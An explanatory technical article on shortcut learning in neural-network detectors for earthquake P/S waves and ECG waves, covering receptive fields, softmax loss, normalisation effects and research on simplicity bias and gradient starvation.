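# Shortcut learning in signal detectors: telling two similar waves apart by contrast, and how to find out

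## What is a wave detector, and what is a shortcut?

A wave detector is a program that outputs whether a given kind of wave occurs in a recorded signal, and usually when. Seismologists use detectors to time the arrival of earthquake waves at a recording station. Medical software uses them to mark the parts of each heartbeat in an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity. Most recent detectors are neural networks, which are functions with many thousands of adjustable numbers. Training tunes these numbers until the outputs match the labels that human experts put on example recordings. In earthquake monitoring, these networks have almost completely replaced human analysts and older programs, according to Understanding AI's *How AI is shaking up the study of earthquakes*.

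Training labels specify what a network should output, but not how it should arrive at that output. A network trained to find one wave, the target, may learn what that wave looks like, or it may learn to find a more conspicuous wave nearby and use it to locate the target. The two methods can score equally well on recordings like those in the training data, and the difference shows only when the neighbouring wave is missing or altered. Machine-learning researchers call a rule that depends on such an incidental regularity a shortcut.

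### Two signals with neighbouring waves

An earthquake sends two kinds of wave through solid rock. In the P wave ("primary"), the rock vibrates along the direction of travel, as air does in sound. In the S wave ("secondary"), the rock moves at right angles to that direction, like a shaken rope. According to the USGS, the United States' geological survey, S waves travel at about 60% of the speed of P waves, so they always arrive later. IRIS's *Seismic Waves*, a teaching animation, gives speeds in rock of roughly 6 kilometres per second for P waves and 4 for S waves. At those speeds, the delay grows by one second for every 12 kilometres travelled, so seismologists can use it to calculate the distance to an earthquake.

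A seismometer records motion on three components: vertical, north–south and east–west. On all three, the P and S waves each appear as an onset of shaking followed by a tail of scattered waves, called the coda, but they differ in direction and size. Lomax, Bagagli and colleagues (2024) describe P motion as mainly vertical, and S motion as often stronger on the horizontal components and typically larger, in *Effects on a Deep-Learning, Seismic Arrival-Time Picker of Domain-Knowledge Based Preprocessing*. The S wave is also harder to time because it arrives during the P wave's coda rather than when the ground is quiet.

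A heartbeat trace has three prominent parts. The figures below come from Martinek, Ladrova and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced Bioelectrical Signal Processing Methods*.

| Part | What produces it | Height | Duration | Main frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P wave | activation of the atria, the upper chambers | 0.1–0.2 mV | 60–80 ms | up to 5 Hz |
| QRS complex | activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers | about 1 mV | 80–120 ms | 10–20 Hz |
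| T wave | electrical recovery of the ventricles | 0.1–0.3 mV | 120–160 ms | 0.5–7 Hz |

The QRS complex is a sharp spike, unlike almost anything else in the trace. The P and T waves are low, slow bumps whose heights and frequencies overlap. The T wave lasts longer, but *Computational Diagnostic Techniques for Electrocardiogram Signal Analysis* gives the P wave 80 to 110 milliseconds, which narrows the difference. The two waves are much easier to tell apart by position, because the P wave begins 0.12 to 0.2 seconds before the QRS complex and the T wave comes after it.

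The earthquake P wave and the heartbeat P wave have nothing in common but the letter. One is a pressure wave in rock and the other a change of voltage at the skin. (Nor does the S in QRS have anything to do with earthquake S waves.)

### From a window of signal to a score

PhaseNet, an earthquake detector from Stanford, is a convenient example of how other detectors work. Zhu and Beroza (2018) introduced it in *PhaseNet*, and *Evaluating PhaseNet on Teleseismic Data with MsPASS* (2026) still describes it as widely used in benchmarks and in the development of new methods. The network processes one window, or fixed stretch of signal, at a time. Each window lasts 30 seconds and has three components, each sampled 100 times per second.

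The basic operation is convolution, in which the network slides a short row of weights, the kernel, along the signal. At each position, it multiplies the samples under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the signal resembles the pattern in the weights. Because the weights stay the same throughout the window, a pattern produces the same response wherever it occurs. PhaseNet's kernels are 7 samples wide, or 0.07 seconds. After each convolution, the network sets negative values to zero and passes the result to further kernels. At four stages it also moves the kernel in steps of 4 samples (the stride), which shortens the sequence, so each later kernel covers a longer piece of the original signal. The second half of the network expands the sequence back to one output per sample.

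The stretch of input that can influence a given output is that output's receptive field. For a simple chain of $L$ layers, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its length from the kernel widths $k_l$ and the strides $s_l$:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Four convolutions with PhaseNet's width and stride have a receptive field of $1 + 6\,(1 + 4 + 16 + 64) = 511$ samples, about 5 seconds. One more convolution of the same width adds $6 \times 256 = 1{,}536$ samples, or another 15 seconds. PhaseNet has more layers, and Lomax and colleagues put the receptive field of its deepest layer at about 26 seconds. In the review file that the journal Seismica published with a later detector, the developers estimated about 10,000 samples, or 100 seconds, for PhaseNet as a whole. By either estimate, the field is nearly as long as the window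 or longer. An output at the moment the S wave arrives can therefore depend on a P wave many seconds earlier.

A network need not use its whole theoretical receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the inputs with real influence occupy only a fraction of that field, with a bell-shaped profile. The formula for the theoretical field therefore gives an upper limit on the input a network can use.

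Earthquake detectors usually use windows of 30 to 60 seconds, according to *Towards End-to-End Earthquake Monitoring Using a Multitask Deep Learning Model* (2025), but some use far shorter ones. In *Generalized Seismic Phase Detection with Deep Learning*, Ross, Meier and colleagues (2018) trained a network on 4-second windows, each labelled P, S or noise. They centred the P and S windows on the arrival that an analyst had marked, and took the noise windows from just before the P wave. A window that short leaves out most neighbouring waves, but at a station 7 kilometres from a swarm of small earthquakes in California, the S wave followed the P wave by about one second, so both fell into the same window. The network tended to label the window after whichever wave was closer to the centre.

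PhaseNet's last layer produces three raw numbers for each moment $t$: $z_{\text{noise}}$, $z_{\text{P}}$ and $z_{\text{S}}$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. The one for S is

$$q_{\text{S}} = \frac{\exp(z_{\text{S}})}{\exp(z_{\text{noise}}) + \exp(z_{\text{P}}) + \exp(z_{\text{S}})}$$

and the other two have their own score on top.

Raw scores of 2 for S, 1 for P and 0 for noise become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The three always add up to 1, so P can rise only if S or noise falls. This trade-off is between classes at one moment, so any comparison between two waves at different moments has to happen in the earlier layers.

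Training lowers the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the labels $p$, which for P and S are narrow bumps around the times an analyst marked:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t}\big[\,p_{\text{noise}}(t)\log q_{\text{noise}}(t) + p_{\text{P}}(t)\log q_{\text{P}}(t) + p_{\text{S}}(t)\log q_{\text{S}}(t)\,\big]$$

The loss depends only on the output and the label, so a network is not penalized for using the P wave to place its S probability correctly.

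A threshold then turns probabilities into detections. Zhu and Beroza counted a peak above 0.5 as an arrival. Ross and colleagues used 0.98 on continuous recordings, and noted that a lower threshold finds more earthquakes but also produces more false alarms.

Heartbeat detectors follow much the same scheme. The detector in *Decoder Design Matters for ECG Delineation* (Scharpf, Han and colleagues, 2026) takes 10 seconds of signal at 250 samples per second and, for each sample, computes a softmax over four classes: background, P wave, QRS complex and T wave. It assigns each sample the most probable class, without a threshold, and a wave begins and ends where an unbroken run of its class does. A resting heart beats around ten times in 10 seconds, so every wave in the window has plenty of neighbours.

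### Shortcut learning

The term "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which grouped a number of known failures under one name. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this problem: look at the shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or look at the location. All three also work on new pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on those pictures can't show which rule the network learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects to other corners, the network did no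 better than random guessing, because it had learned to use location.

Nothing in the training data marked this rule as wrong. *Shortcuts*, an article in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, stresses that shape and location were both valid solutions and that the preference for shape is human. A rule produced by training is a shortcut when it differs from the rule that people intended.

The same problem occurs in real use. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass fail on cows at the beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because rates differ between hospitals.

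Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give the idea a formal statement. Their own problem is remote from waves (predicting which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given mathematical problem), but the definition applies to any predictor. Let $z$ be the input and $y$ the correct answer, and split the input into two parts, $z = (z_{\text{core}}, z_{\text{spurious}})$. Write $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}$ for the distribution of the data in training and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}$ for the distribution in use, and read $\perp$ as "is independent of" and the vertical bar as "given". The two parts are a core feature and a spurious feature if

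$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{train}}} y \mid z_{\text{core}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}} y \mid z_{\text{core}}$$

In training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, but in use it adds none. Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious feature. The words "given $z_{\text{core}}$" matter because even a network that reads the core feature accurately can lower its training error by also using the spurious one, just as grass helps identify a blurred brown shape.

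In their experiment, they stretched the numerical values of the test problems without changing how the algorithms behaved. A model that used all available features had an $R^2$ of 0.85 on the original problems (1 is perfect prediction, 0 no better than always guessing the average) and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both. An ordinary test, using only the original problems, would have favoured the first model even though it did worse on the stretched ones.

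### The contrast shortcut

A *contrast shortcut* (not an established term) identifies the target wave by its relation to a neighbouring wave instead of by its own shape. Two examples are "the first burst of shaking is P and the second is S" and "the low bump before the spike is the P wave and the one after it is the T wave". An own-shape rule uses only properties of the target itself, such as the sideways motion of an S wave. Convolution gives little protection against contrast shortcuts, because "after the other wave" is a relative position, and a network can use it wherever one receptive field holds both waves. This differs from the location shortcut with the stars and moons, which Geirhos and colleagues remark a convolutional network could not have taken, since it responds to a pattern in the same way everywhere.

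Training data often make a contrast shortcut possible. For PhaseNet, Zhu and Beroza kept only recordings on which analysts had timed both a P and an S wave, 779,514 in total. PhaseNet could have learned a contrast shortcut from such data, but this doesn't prove that it did. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza (2025) report a suggestive case in *Picking Regional Seismic Phase Arrival Times with Deep Learning*. They ran PhaseNet on an earthquake off Chile whose nearest station was about 391 kilometres away. At that distance the S wave arrives more than 30 seconds after the P wave, so no PhaseNet window holds both arrivals. PhaseNet picked no S waves, and at some stations it scored the arriving S wave higher as P than as S. A "first burst is P" rule would produce this error, but the distance alone might too, since PhaseNet's training data stopped at 140 kilometres and waves change as they travel.

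Unlike a hospital token, which has no part in pneumonia, the neighbouring P wave belongs to the same earthquake as the S wave, and physics guarantees that it arrives first. In most recordings, the P wave carries information about where the S wave is, even for a network that reads the S wave's own shape, so it is not spurious under Tanaka and colleagues' second condition. It comes close to being spurious only in uses where the link breaks, such as when a window opens after the P wave has passed or when two earthquakes overlap. Whether relying on a neighbour is a shortcut or a legitimate use of context therefore depends on the data the detector will face.

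Practitioners openly use neighbouring waves to help identify a wave. Aguilar Suarez and Beroza gave their detector a 300-second window to hold both waves of a distant earthquake, with context on either side. The heartbeat software in *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) allows only one T wave per beat. Its neural network often misses P waves that no QRS complex follows, so the software searches for these separately, using a template of the P wave's shape. In *Machine learning approaches to seismic event classification in the Ostrava region* (2025), a study of Czech seismic records, the researchers took arrival times from PhaseNet and discarded any record in which the S wave did not come after the P wave.

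Such a check is sensible as long as the detector recognises each wave by its own features. If the detector labels waves by order of arrival, the wave it labels S will follow the one it labels P in every record where it finds both. The check will then remove none of these records, even those where the detector has mistaken two bursts of noise for an earthquake.

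## How can a network tell two waves apart without learning what either looks like?

A network needs only some difference between waves A and B to label them, and that difference doesn't have to be in the shape of either wave. A detector with just two classes shows that the training loss allows this.

### The loss compares scores

Suppose a network gives each wave two scores, $z_A$ and $z_B$. The softmax probability of B is

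$$q_B = \frac{e^{z_B}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_B - z_A)}}$$

where the second form comes from dividing top and bottom by $e^{z_B}$. If the wave really is a B, the cross-entropy loss is

$$-\log q_B = \log\left(1 + e^{-(z_B - z_A)}\right)$$

Only the difference between the scores appears. Adding a constant $c$ to both multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, which cancels:

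$$\frac{e^{z_B + c}}{e^{z_A + c} + e^{z_B + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_B}}{e^c\,(e^{z_A} + e^{z_B})} = q_B$$

For a B wave, scores of 1 for A and 3 for B give a probability of 0.88 for B and a loss of 0.13, and so do scores of 101 and 103. Adding the same constant to both scores changes neither value, and the constant can be different for every input, as *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out. The slope of the loss is $q_B - 1$ with respect to $z_B$ and $q_A$ with respect to $z_A$. These slopes add up to zero, which *The Z-loss* (2016) describes as competition between the scores. In the example they are −0.12 and +0.12, so training pushes B's score up as strongly as it pushes A's down.

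The score for B therefore doesn't measure how much a wave resembles a B. A network could hold $z_A$ at zero for every input and put the whole difference into $z_B$ without changing any probability. It would then need no description of A, because it would treat whatever scored low for B as A. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, trained the free constant to represent how probable the input itself is. An ordinary classifier doesn't estimate this, and it has to divide 100% among its classes however strange the input is.

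The noise class in detectors such as PhaseNet adds a second difference to learn. Almost any abrupt rise in shaking separates a wave from noise, so this class doesn't force the network to learn what distinguishes P from S. In *Deep learning for seismic phase detection and picking in the aftershock zone*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2019) timed aftershocks of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China from the smoothed logarithm of the ratio of a wave's probability to the noise probability. Before smoothing, this logarithm is $z_P - z_{\text{noise}}$ for P waves and $z_S - z_{\text{noise}}$ for S waves.

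Other training methods require the network to learn more. A generative classifier, for example, learns how probable the entire input is under each class and then compares the classes. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that an ordinary classifier can reach a low loss using a few spurious features, whereas a generative model has to account for every feature, including the core ones. But a wave detector's input includes the neighbouring wave, so a generative model would learn that too.

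An ordinary network could still learn both shapes and reach an equally low loss. Whether it learns both depends on the data and on how training proceeds.

### When order outweighs shape

Suppose every training window contains an A followed by a B, and the network measures each wave's shape and whether another wave came before it in the window. Noise blurs the shape, so shape indicates the right label only three times in four. B always follows another wave and A never does, so order indicates the right label except for the one time in a hundred when the network misses an earlier wave or detects one in noise. The odds of getting the right label are therefore 3 to 1 from shape and 99 to 1 from order.

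If the two measurements err independently within each class, and A and B are equally common, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds, which means that their logarithms add:

$$\log\frac{P(B \mid \text{shape, order})}{P(A \mid \text{shape, order})} = \log\frac{P(\text{shape} \mid B)}{P(\text{shape} \mid A)} + \log\frac{P(\text{order} \mid B)}{P(\text{order} \mid A)}$$

Average cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones, so this sum is the value of $z_B - z_A$ that minimises the training loss. When the wave is a B and both cues are right, the sum is $\log 3 + \log 99 \approx 1.1 + 4.6 = 5.7$. That corresponds to odds of 297 to 1, or a probability of 99.7% for B.

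If A is cut away, for instance by opening the window after A has passed, B's shape still favours B 3 to 1, but the absence of an earlier wave favours A 99 to 1. The sum becomes $1.1 - 4.6 = -3.5$, or 33 to 1 for A, so the detector labels the B as an A and gives that label a probability of 97%. The calculation is correct given the training data, in which 99 of every 100 waves without a visible predecessor were A waves.

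In this example, the detector follows order whenever order and shape disagree, so its accuracy on ordinary windows is 99% with or without shape. Adding shape lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.056 to 0.051, so training pushes the network only weakly to learn it. When A is removed, accuracy on B falls to 1%, because the detector is right only when it mistakes noise for an earlier wave. A detector using shape alone would still be right 75% of the time.

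The odds of 99 to 1 depend on how the training windows are chosen. *Which picker fits my data?* (Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues, 2021) compared six neural-network detectors on eight datasets and drew a third of the training windows at random from the full recordings, so a window could start between the P and the S wave. Suppose that one B in ten had no A before it, with the classes still equally common. The absence of an earlier wave would then favour A by about 9 to 1, and the detector would still favour A by 3 to 1 when shown a lone B. Shape would outweigh the missing earlier wave only once about a third of all Bs had no A before them.

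Real cues are also less independent than these. Noise that blurs a wave's shape may hide the wave before it as well, and adding the log-odds of dependent cues overstates the evidence.

It is harder to say how much real detectors gain from the signal around an arrival. Münchmeyer and colleagues tested detectors on classifying single arrivals as P or S, and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for guessing. EQTransformer, which has a 60-second window, averaged 0.95, and PhaseNet averaged 0.86. Münchmeyer and colleagues attribute the difference to EQTransformer's wider context. But the network of Ross and colleagues averaged 0.90 with a 4-second window, shorter than PhaseNet's, so window length can't be the whole explanation. A longer window also gives a better measure of the background noise, so a benefit from context doesn't have to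 come from the order of the arrivals.

### When the largest wave sets the scale

Earthquakes differ enormously in size, so most detectors rescale each recording before the network receives it. This rescaling alone can create a contrast shortcut.

Suppose A has height 2 and B has height 10. Dividing the window by its maximum gives 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so a network can separate them perfectly with a threshold of 0.6. If B is removed, the maximum becomes 2 and A's scaled height rises to 1.0, so the network labels it B even though A itself has not changed. The rule can recognise A only when the window also contains a larger wave. If A is removed instead, the network still labels B correctly, because B's scaled height stays at 1.0.

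Detectors still use this kind of scaling. *GreenPhase* (2026) rescales every record to run from 0 to 1, to remove differences in amplitude between earthquakes. Ross and colleagues divided each 4-second window by the largest amplitude on any of the three components. In PhaseNet, Zhu and Beroza subtracted each component's mean and divided by its standard deviation, and Kong, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) still describe PhaseNet's input as normalised component by component. A standard deviation depends on the whole window, but a large wave dominates it. If A and B have the same outline and the ground is otherwise still, removing B makes A $\sqrt{(2^2 + 10^2)/2^2} \approx 5.1$ times as tall after scaling, compared with 5 times if the window is divided by its maximum.

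Scaling each component separately also removes the balance between sideways and vertical motion from the wave heights, and that balance is among the clearest properties of an S wave. Suppose an S wave is alone in its window, with height 10 on a horizontal component and 2 on the vertical. Dividing each component by its own maximum makes both heights 1.0. A lone P wave with heights of 1 and 4 also comes out at 1.0 on both. Some of the balance is still visible in how far the wave rises above the noise on each component, and the timing of the wiggles across components is also preserved. Dividing all three components by the same number, as Ross and colleagues did, keeps the balance intact.

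A network can rely on scaled height even when its receptive field is too short to hold both waves, because the scaling happens before the signal reaches the network. Münchmeyer and colleagues put PhaseNet's effective receptive field at only about 4 seconds, far below the theoretical figures. If they are right, PhaseNet can hardly use the order of waves that arrive ten seconds apart, but the height of a P wave in its input still depends on the S wave.

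Rescaling is also a common defence against shortcuts, because it removes information about overall size that a model might misuse. Tanaka and colleagues interpret earlier successes of normalisation this way. But in their own experiment, the model whose accuracy collapsed had received normalised values. Normalisation had removed any overall stretch or offset but kept the relative spacing of the values, which the model relied on. Similarly, in a wave detector, dividing a recording by its maximum removes its overall strength but keeps the ratio between the waves.

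A detector with such a dependence would change its output for a wave as the window slides and a larger neighbour enters or leaves it. *Making Phase-Picking Neural Networks More Consistent and Interpretable* reports that popular earthquake detectors give highly inconsistent scores depending on how the window cuts the recording. Scaling is only one possible cause. The paper's remedy combines shifted training examples with an antialiasing step, which suggests that the inconsistency comes at least partly from how the networks shorten the signal internally.

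Some preprocessing avoids the problem. In the Wenchuan study, Zhu and colleagues passed the signal through a logistic function, which compresses large values towards a ceiling. If its constants are fixed, the function transforms each sample independently, so removing B would leave A unchanged.

### Four rules that agree on ordinary recordings

Order and relative size are two ways to find a wave without knowing its shape. The zero score for A suggests another, exclusion, in which the network learns the shape of B and treats every other wave as an A. Let A be the target, with B as its larger neighbour that always comes later. Four rules can then find A:

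- *Own shape:* A is a wave with A's shape.
- *Order:* A is the first wave in the window.
- *Relative size:* A is a wave with a larger one in the same window.
- *Exclusion:* A is any wave without B's shape.

On a test set of 1,000 windows in which a clear A precedes a larger, equally clear B, every rule labels all 2,000 waves correctly, so no score computed from those labels can distinguish the rules. If noise blurs the shapes, the own-shape rule will do worse than the order rule, as in the example with 75% and 99%.

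Published scores have the same limitation. *PickBlue* (2023) tested versions of PhaseNet and EQTransformer for seismometers on the ocean floor, and neither confused P with S in more than 0.4% of cases. The test counted a P pick as a confusion if it was closer to the analyst's S time than to the P time. That comparison requires both waves, so a detector that relied only on their order could have scored just as well.

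Münchmeyer and colleagues found a detector that did exploit the layout of its data. In recordings from the US National Earthquake Information Center, the arrival was always at the same position in EQTransformer's 60-second window. EQTransformer can use the whole window at once, so it could time arrivals by giving a constant answer, and its timing errors on these recordings were exceptionally small. On other datasets, it did considerably worse than other detectors trained on the Center's recordings, but still better than a constant answer would have, so it had also learned something about the waves.

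Li and colleagues produced the effect with artificial data. The data had one feature that sufficed for perfect classification, a spurious one that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. Logistic regression, which is trained like a softmax classifier, was about as accurate as a simple generative classifier on ordinary test data, but much less accurate on the examples where the spurious feature was misleading. When the reliable feature became noisier, the generative classifier lost its advantage and did worse on both kinds of data.

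Altered windows can distinguish the four rules because each predicts a different set of results for them. In the table, "equal sizes" means that A and B have the same height but keep their shapes. In the last column, a smaller wave that is neither an A nor a B replaces A.

| Rule | B removed | A removed | Order reversed | Equal sizes | Unfamiliar wave replaces A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own shape | finds A | reports no A | finds A | finds A | reports no A |
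| Order | finds A | labels B as A | swaps A and B | finds A | labels it A |
| Relative size | labels A as B | reports no A | finds A | labels both B | labels it A |
| Exclusion | finds A | reports no A | finds A | finds A | labels it A |

Removing the neighbour exposes only the relative-size rule here. A detector using the order rule still passes because A is still the first wave. For a detector whose target comes second, such as one for earthquake S waves, removing the earlier neighbour would expose the order rule instead. The own-shape and exclusion rules give the same answers in the first four columns and differ only for the unfamiliar wave.

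Something similar to exclusion happens in real training. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Sub-threshold S-wave Arrivals in Deep Learning Phase Pickers via Shape-Aware Loss*, tracked PhaseNet's output on an example recording during training. The network first learned to recognise noise by its lack of sharp changes in amplitude. P and S were what was left over, and their probability curves grew together around those changes. The curves later separated, and the P curve rose to a full peak while the S curve stuck at about 0.5, as did the curves for many other S waves in the test data. Huang and colleagues attribute this to several causes, including the uncertain timing of S waves, but not to a neighbouring wave. Their observations show that PhaseNet passes through a stage of exclusion, but not which cue it later uses to tell P from S.

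Zhu and Beroza's paper contains a rough version of the equal-sizes test. Strong shaking can exceed a seismometer's range, which cuts off the tops of the waves and makes their recorded heights more similar. PhaseNet still found the S waves in several such recordings. This is evidence against a rule based on height alone, but the P wave still came first, so a rule based on arrival order would also have found the S waves.

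A trained network may also combine several rules, as the sum of log-odds does. Altering one cue may then change a probability without changing the label. If shape had favoured B by 200 to 1 in the earlier example, the lone B would have kept its label, at odds of about 2 to 1. Its probability would have dropped from above 99.99% to 67%, which a count of correct labels would not show.

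## Why does training favour the neighbouring cue?

A neural network starts with random weights, and training changes them in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. This is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when each step uses a small random batch of examples. The early steps mostly strengthen whichever cue lowers the loss fastest. Once that cue produces the right labels, little error remains for learning another. If the neighbouring wave is easier to use than the target's own shape, a detector can learn to rely on the neighbour even though the shape would have worked as well.

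### Simplicity, starvation and availability

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studied this preference with pictures made of two halves. A handwritten 0 always appeared with a car, and a handwritten 1 always with a truck. One network reached 95.4% accuracy using the vehicles alone, yet all four networks trained on the joined pictures used only the digits. Shuffling the vehicles between pictures did not change their performance, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance.

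In another experiment, by Shah and colleagues, networks' preference for a simple cue lowered their accuracy. The simple cue needed only one threshold and was right 95% of the time. The other cues were always right, but their values fell into seven bands that alternated between the two classes. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95% on ordinary test data. When the researchers removed that cue, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded cues and scored 100%.

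*Gradient starvation* is an explanation of how one cue can block another. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to cues of different strength. The earlier example of waves A and B shows the mechanism. There, shape indicates the right label 75% of the time and order 99% of the time. The push on the weight for shape is the network's average remaining error, multiplied by how much more often shape is right than wrong. An untrained network gives each label a probability of 0.5, so its error is 0.5 on every wave. Once it has learned order, its error is 0.01 on the 99% of waves where order is right and 0.99 on the rest:

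$$\text{before: } 0.5 \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 0.25$$

$$\text{after: } (0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99) \times (0.75 - 0.25) \approx 0.01$$

Learning order first makes the push towards shape 25 times weaker. If order were always right, the push would keep shrinking towards zero.

In a related result, Pezeshki and colleagues proved that when there are two cues, strengthening one lowers the network's final response to the other. The proof treats the output as a linear function of the weights. It also compares final states, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't explicitly show gradients diminishing during training.

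In one experiment, a network learned to sort coloured digits into low and high. Colour matched the training label 80 to 90% of the time, while the digit matched it only 75% of the time because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The network scored 91.1% in training but 23.7% on test pictures in which the link between colour and label was reversed. A statistically ideal classifier would have followed colour too, so the banded cues are better evidence of a preference for easy cues, because there the easy cue was the less accurate one.

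In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They made cues more available by enlarging them. When one cue was 64 times as large as the other, networks relied on it more than an ideal classifier would, even though it was right 85% of the time and the smaller cue was right 90% of the time. This bias grew with the number of layers. Drawing one object larger than another in pictures had a similar effect.

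An approximate rule derived for a very wide network with one hidden layer is that the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product $a\mu$, where $a$ is the cue's size in the input and $\mu$ measures how predictive it is. A cue that is right half the time has a $\mu$ of 0, one right 75% of the time has 0.67, and one right 90% of the time has 1.28. The 75% cue therefore outweighs the 90% cue once it is more than $1.28/0.67 \approx 1.9$ times as large.

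Availability and predictivity are partly linked in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut in trained models and found that availability rose with the shortcut's correlation with the true label.

### How reliable does the easy cue have to be?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, directly varied the reliability of a texture cue. They laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object, with one texture for each kind, and changed how often texture and object matched in training. They then tested on pictures in which the two conflicted. In the version below, they trained only a simple classifier on fixed image features, most of them from pretrained networks.

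| Texture matches object in training | Accuracy with matches as in training | Accuracy when they conflict | Conflicting pictures labelled by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 58% | 57% | 5% |
| 25% | 72% | 55% | 10% |
| 50% | 84% | 51% | 18% |
| 75% | 91% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% | 86% |

The ordinary score rises while accuracy on conflicting pictures falls. Most of the fall comes between 75% and 100%, when the last exceptions disappear.

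Texture became the dominant cue sooner when Park and colleagues trained whole networks. These networks labelled 56% of conflicting pictures by texture after training with 50% matches, and 75% after training with 75% matches. The benefit of unreliable textures was also short-lived. Networks first trained with 10% matches got 30.5% of conflicting pictures right, but only 4.7% after one more pass through training data rich in the shortcut, and none after 48 passes.

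Degrading the training pictures didn't help as long as texture still predicted the label. The simple classifiers trained on these pictures got only 6% of pictures with conflicting cues right.

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues produced a similar failure in one-dimensional signals, which are closer to wave recordings. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification* (2025), they took 40 two-class datasets and added a spike at the first point of every training example of one class, leaving the test data unchanged. They then trained a convolutional network on each dataset. At least 24 were clearly affected, judging by test loss. On GunPoint, a dataset of recorded hand movements, accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. Three of the 24 affected datasets contain ECGs.

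The spike was an extreme case because it identified the class perfectly in training and never appeared in testing. Many of the training sets were also tiny, some with only 20 examples. The experiment shows that a classifier can rely on a single sample out of hundreds instead of the rest of the signal, but up to 16 datasets showed no clear effect.

These studies each measure reliance in their own way. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, offer a general definition, which compares two features on pairs of samples where they conflict. For waves, the features could be order and shape. Let $\Omega_{\text{order}}$ contain pairs of waves that differ in order but have the same shape, and $\Omega_{\text{shape}}$ pairs that differ in shape but have the same order. For a detector $f$ and true labels $y$, the score on each set is

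$$S_k = P\big(f(x_i) = f(x_j)\big) - P\big(y_i = y_j\big), \qquad (x_i, x_j) \in \Omega_k$$

$S$ is how much more often the detector gives two waves the same label than it should. Order is a shortcut relative to shape if $S_{\text{order}} < S_{\text{shape}}$, and the shortcut bias is $(S_{\text{shape}} - S_{\text{order}})/2$.

Suppose shape determines the true label. A detector that uses only order gives different labels to the two waves of every pair in $\Omega_{\text{order}}$, although their true labels agree, and scores −1. It gives the same label to both waves of every pair in $\Omega_{\text{shape}}$, although their true labels differ, and scores 1. Its bias is 1, whereas a perfect own-shape detector has a bias of 0. If A comes before B in every recording, both sets are empty and the bias is undefined, so measuring it requires unusual or altered recordings.

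### When networks learn the harder cue

Exceptions to the easy cue can help a network learn the harder one. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither is informative alone. A third input agrees with the label except in a share $\lambda$ of examples. They proved that a two-layer network learns the third input first and then fails on almost all the exceptions. This happens even with about enough data to learn the two-input rule if the third input were uninformative. But the proof requires $\lambda$ to approach zero as the number of inputs grows.

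In their simulations, the harder rule stayed suppressed when one example in ten was an exception, but emerged when exceptions were more common. The network still kept the easy cue, in separate neurons. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the harder rule grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is 0.09 with one exception in a hundred and 0.40 with one in ten. The tenfold increase in exceptions makes learning more than four times as fast.

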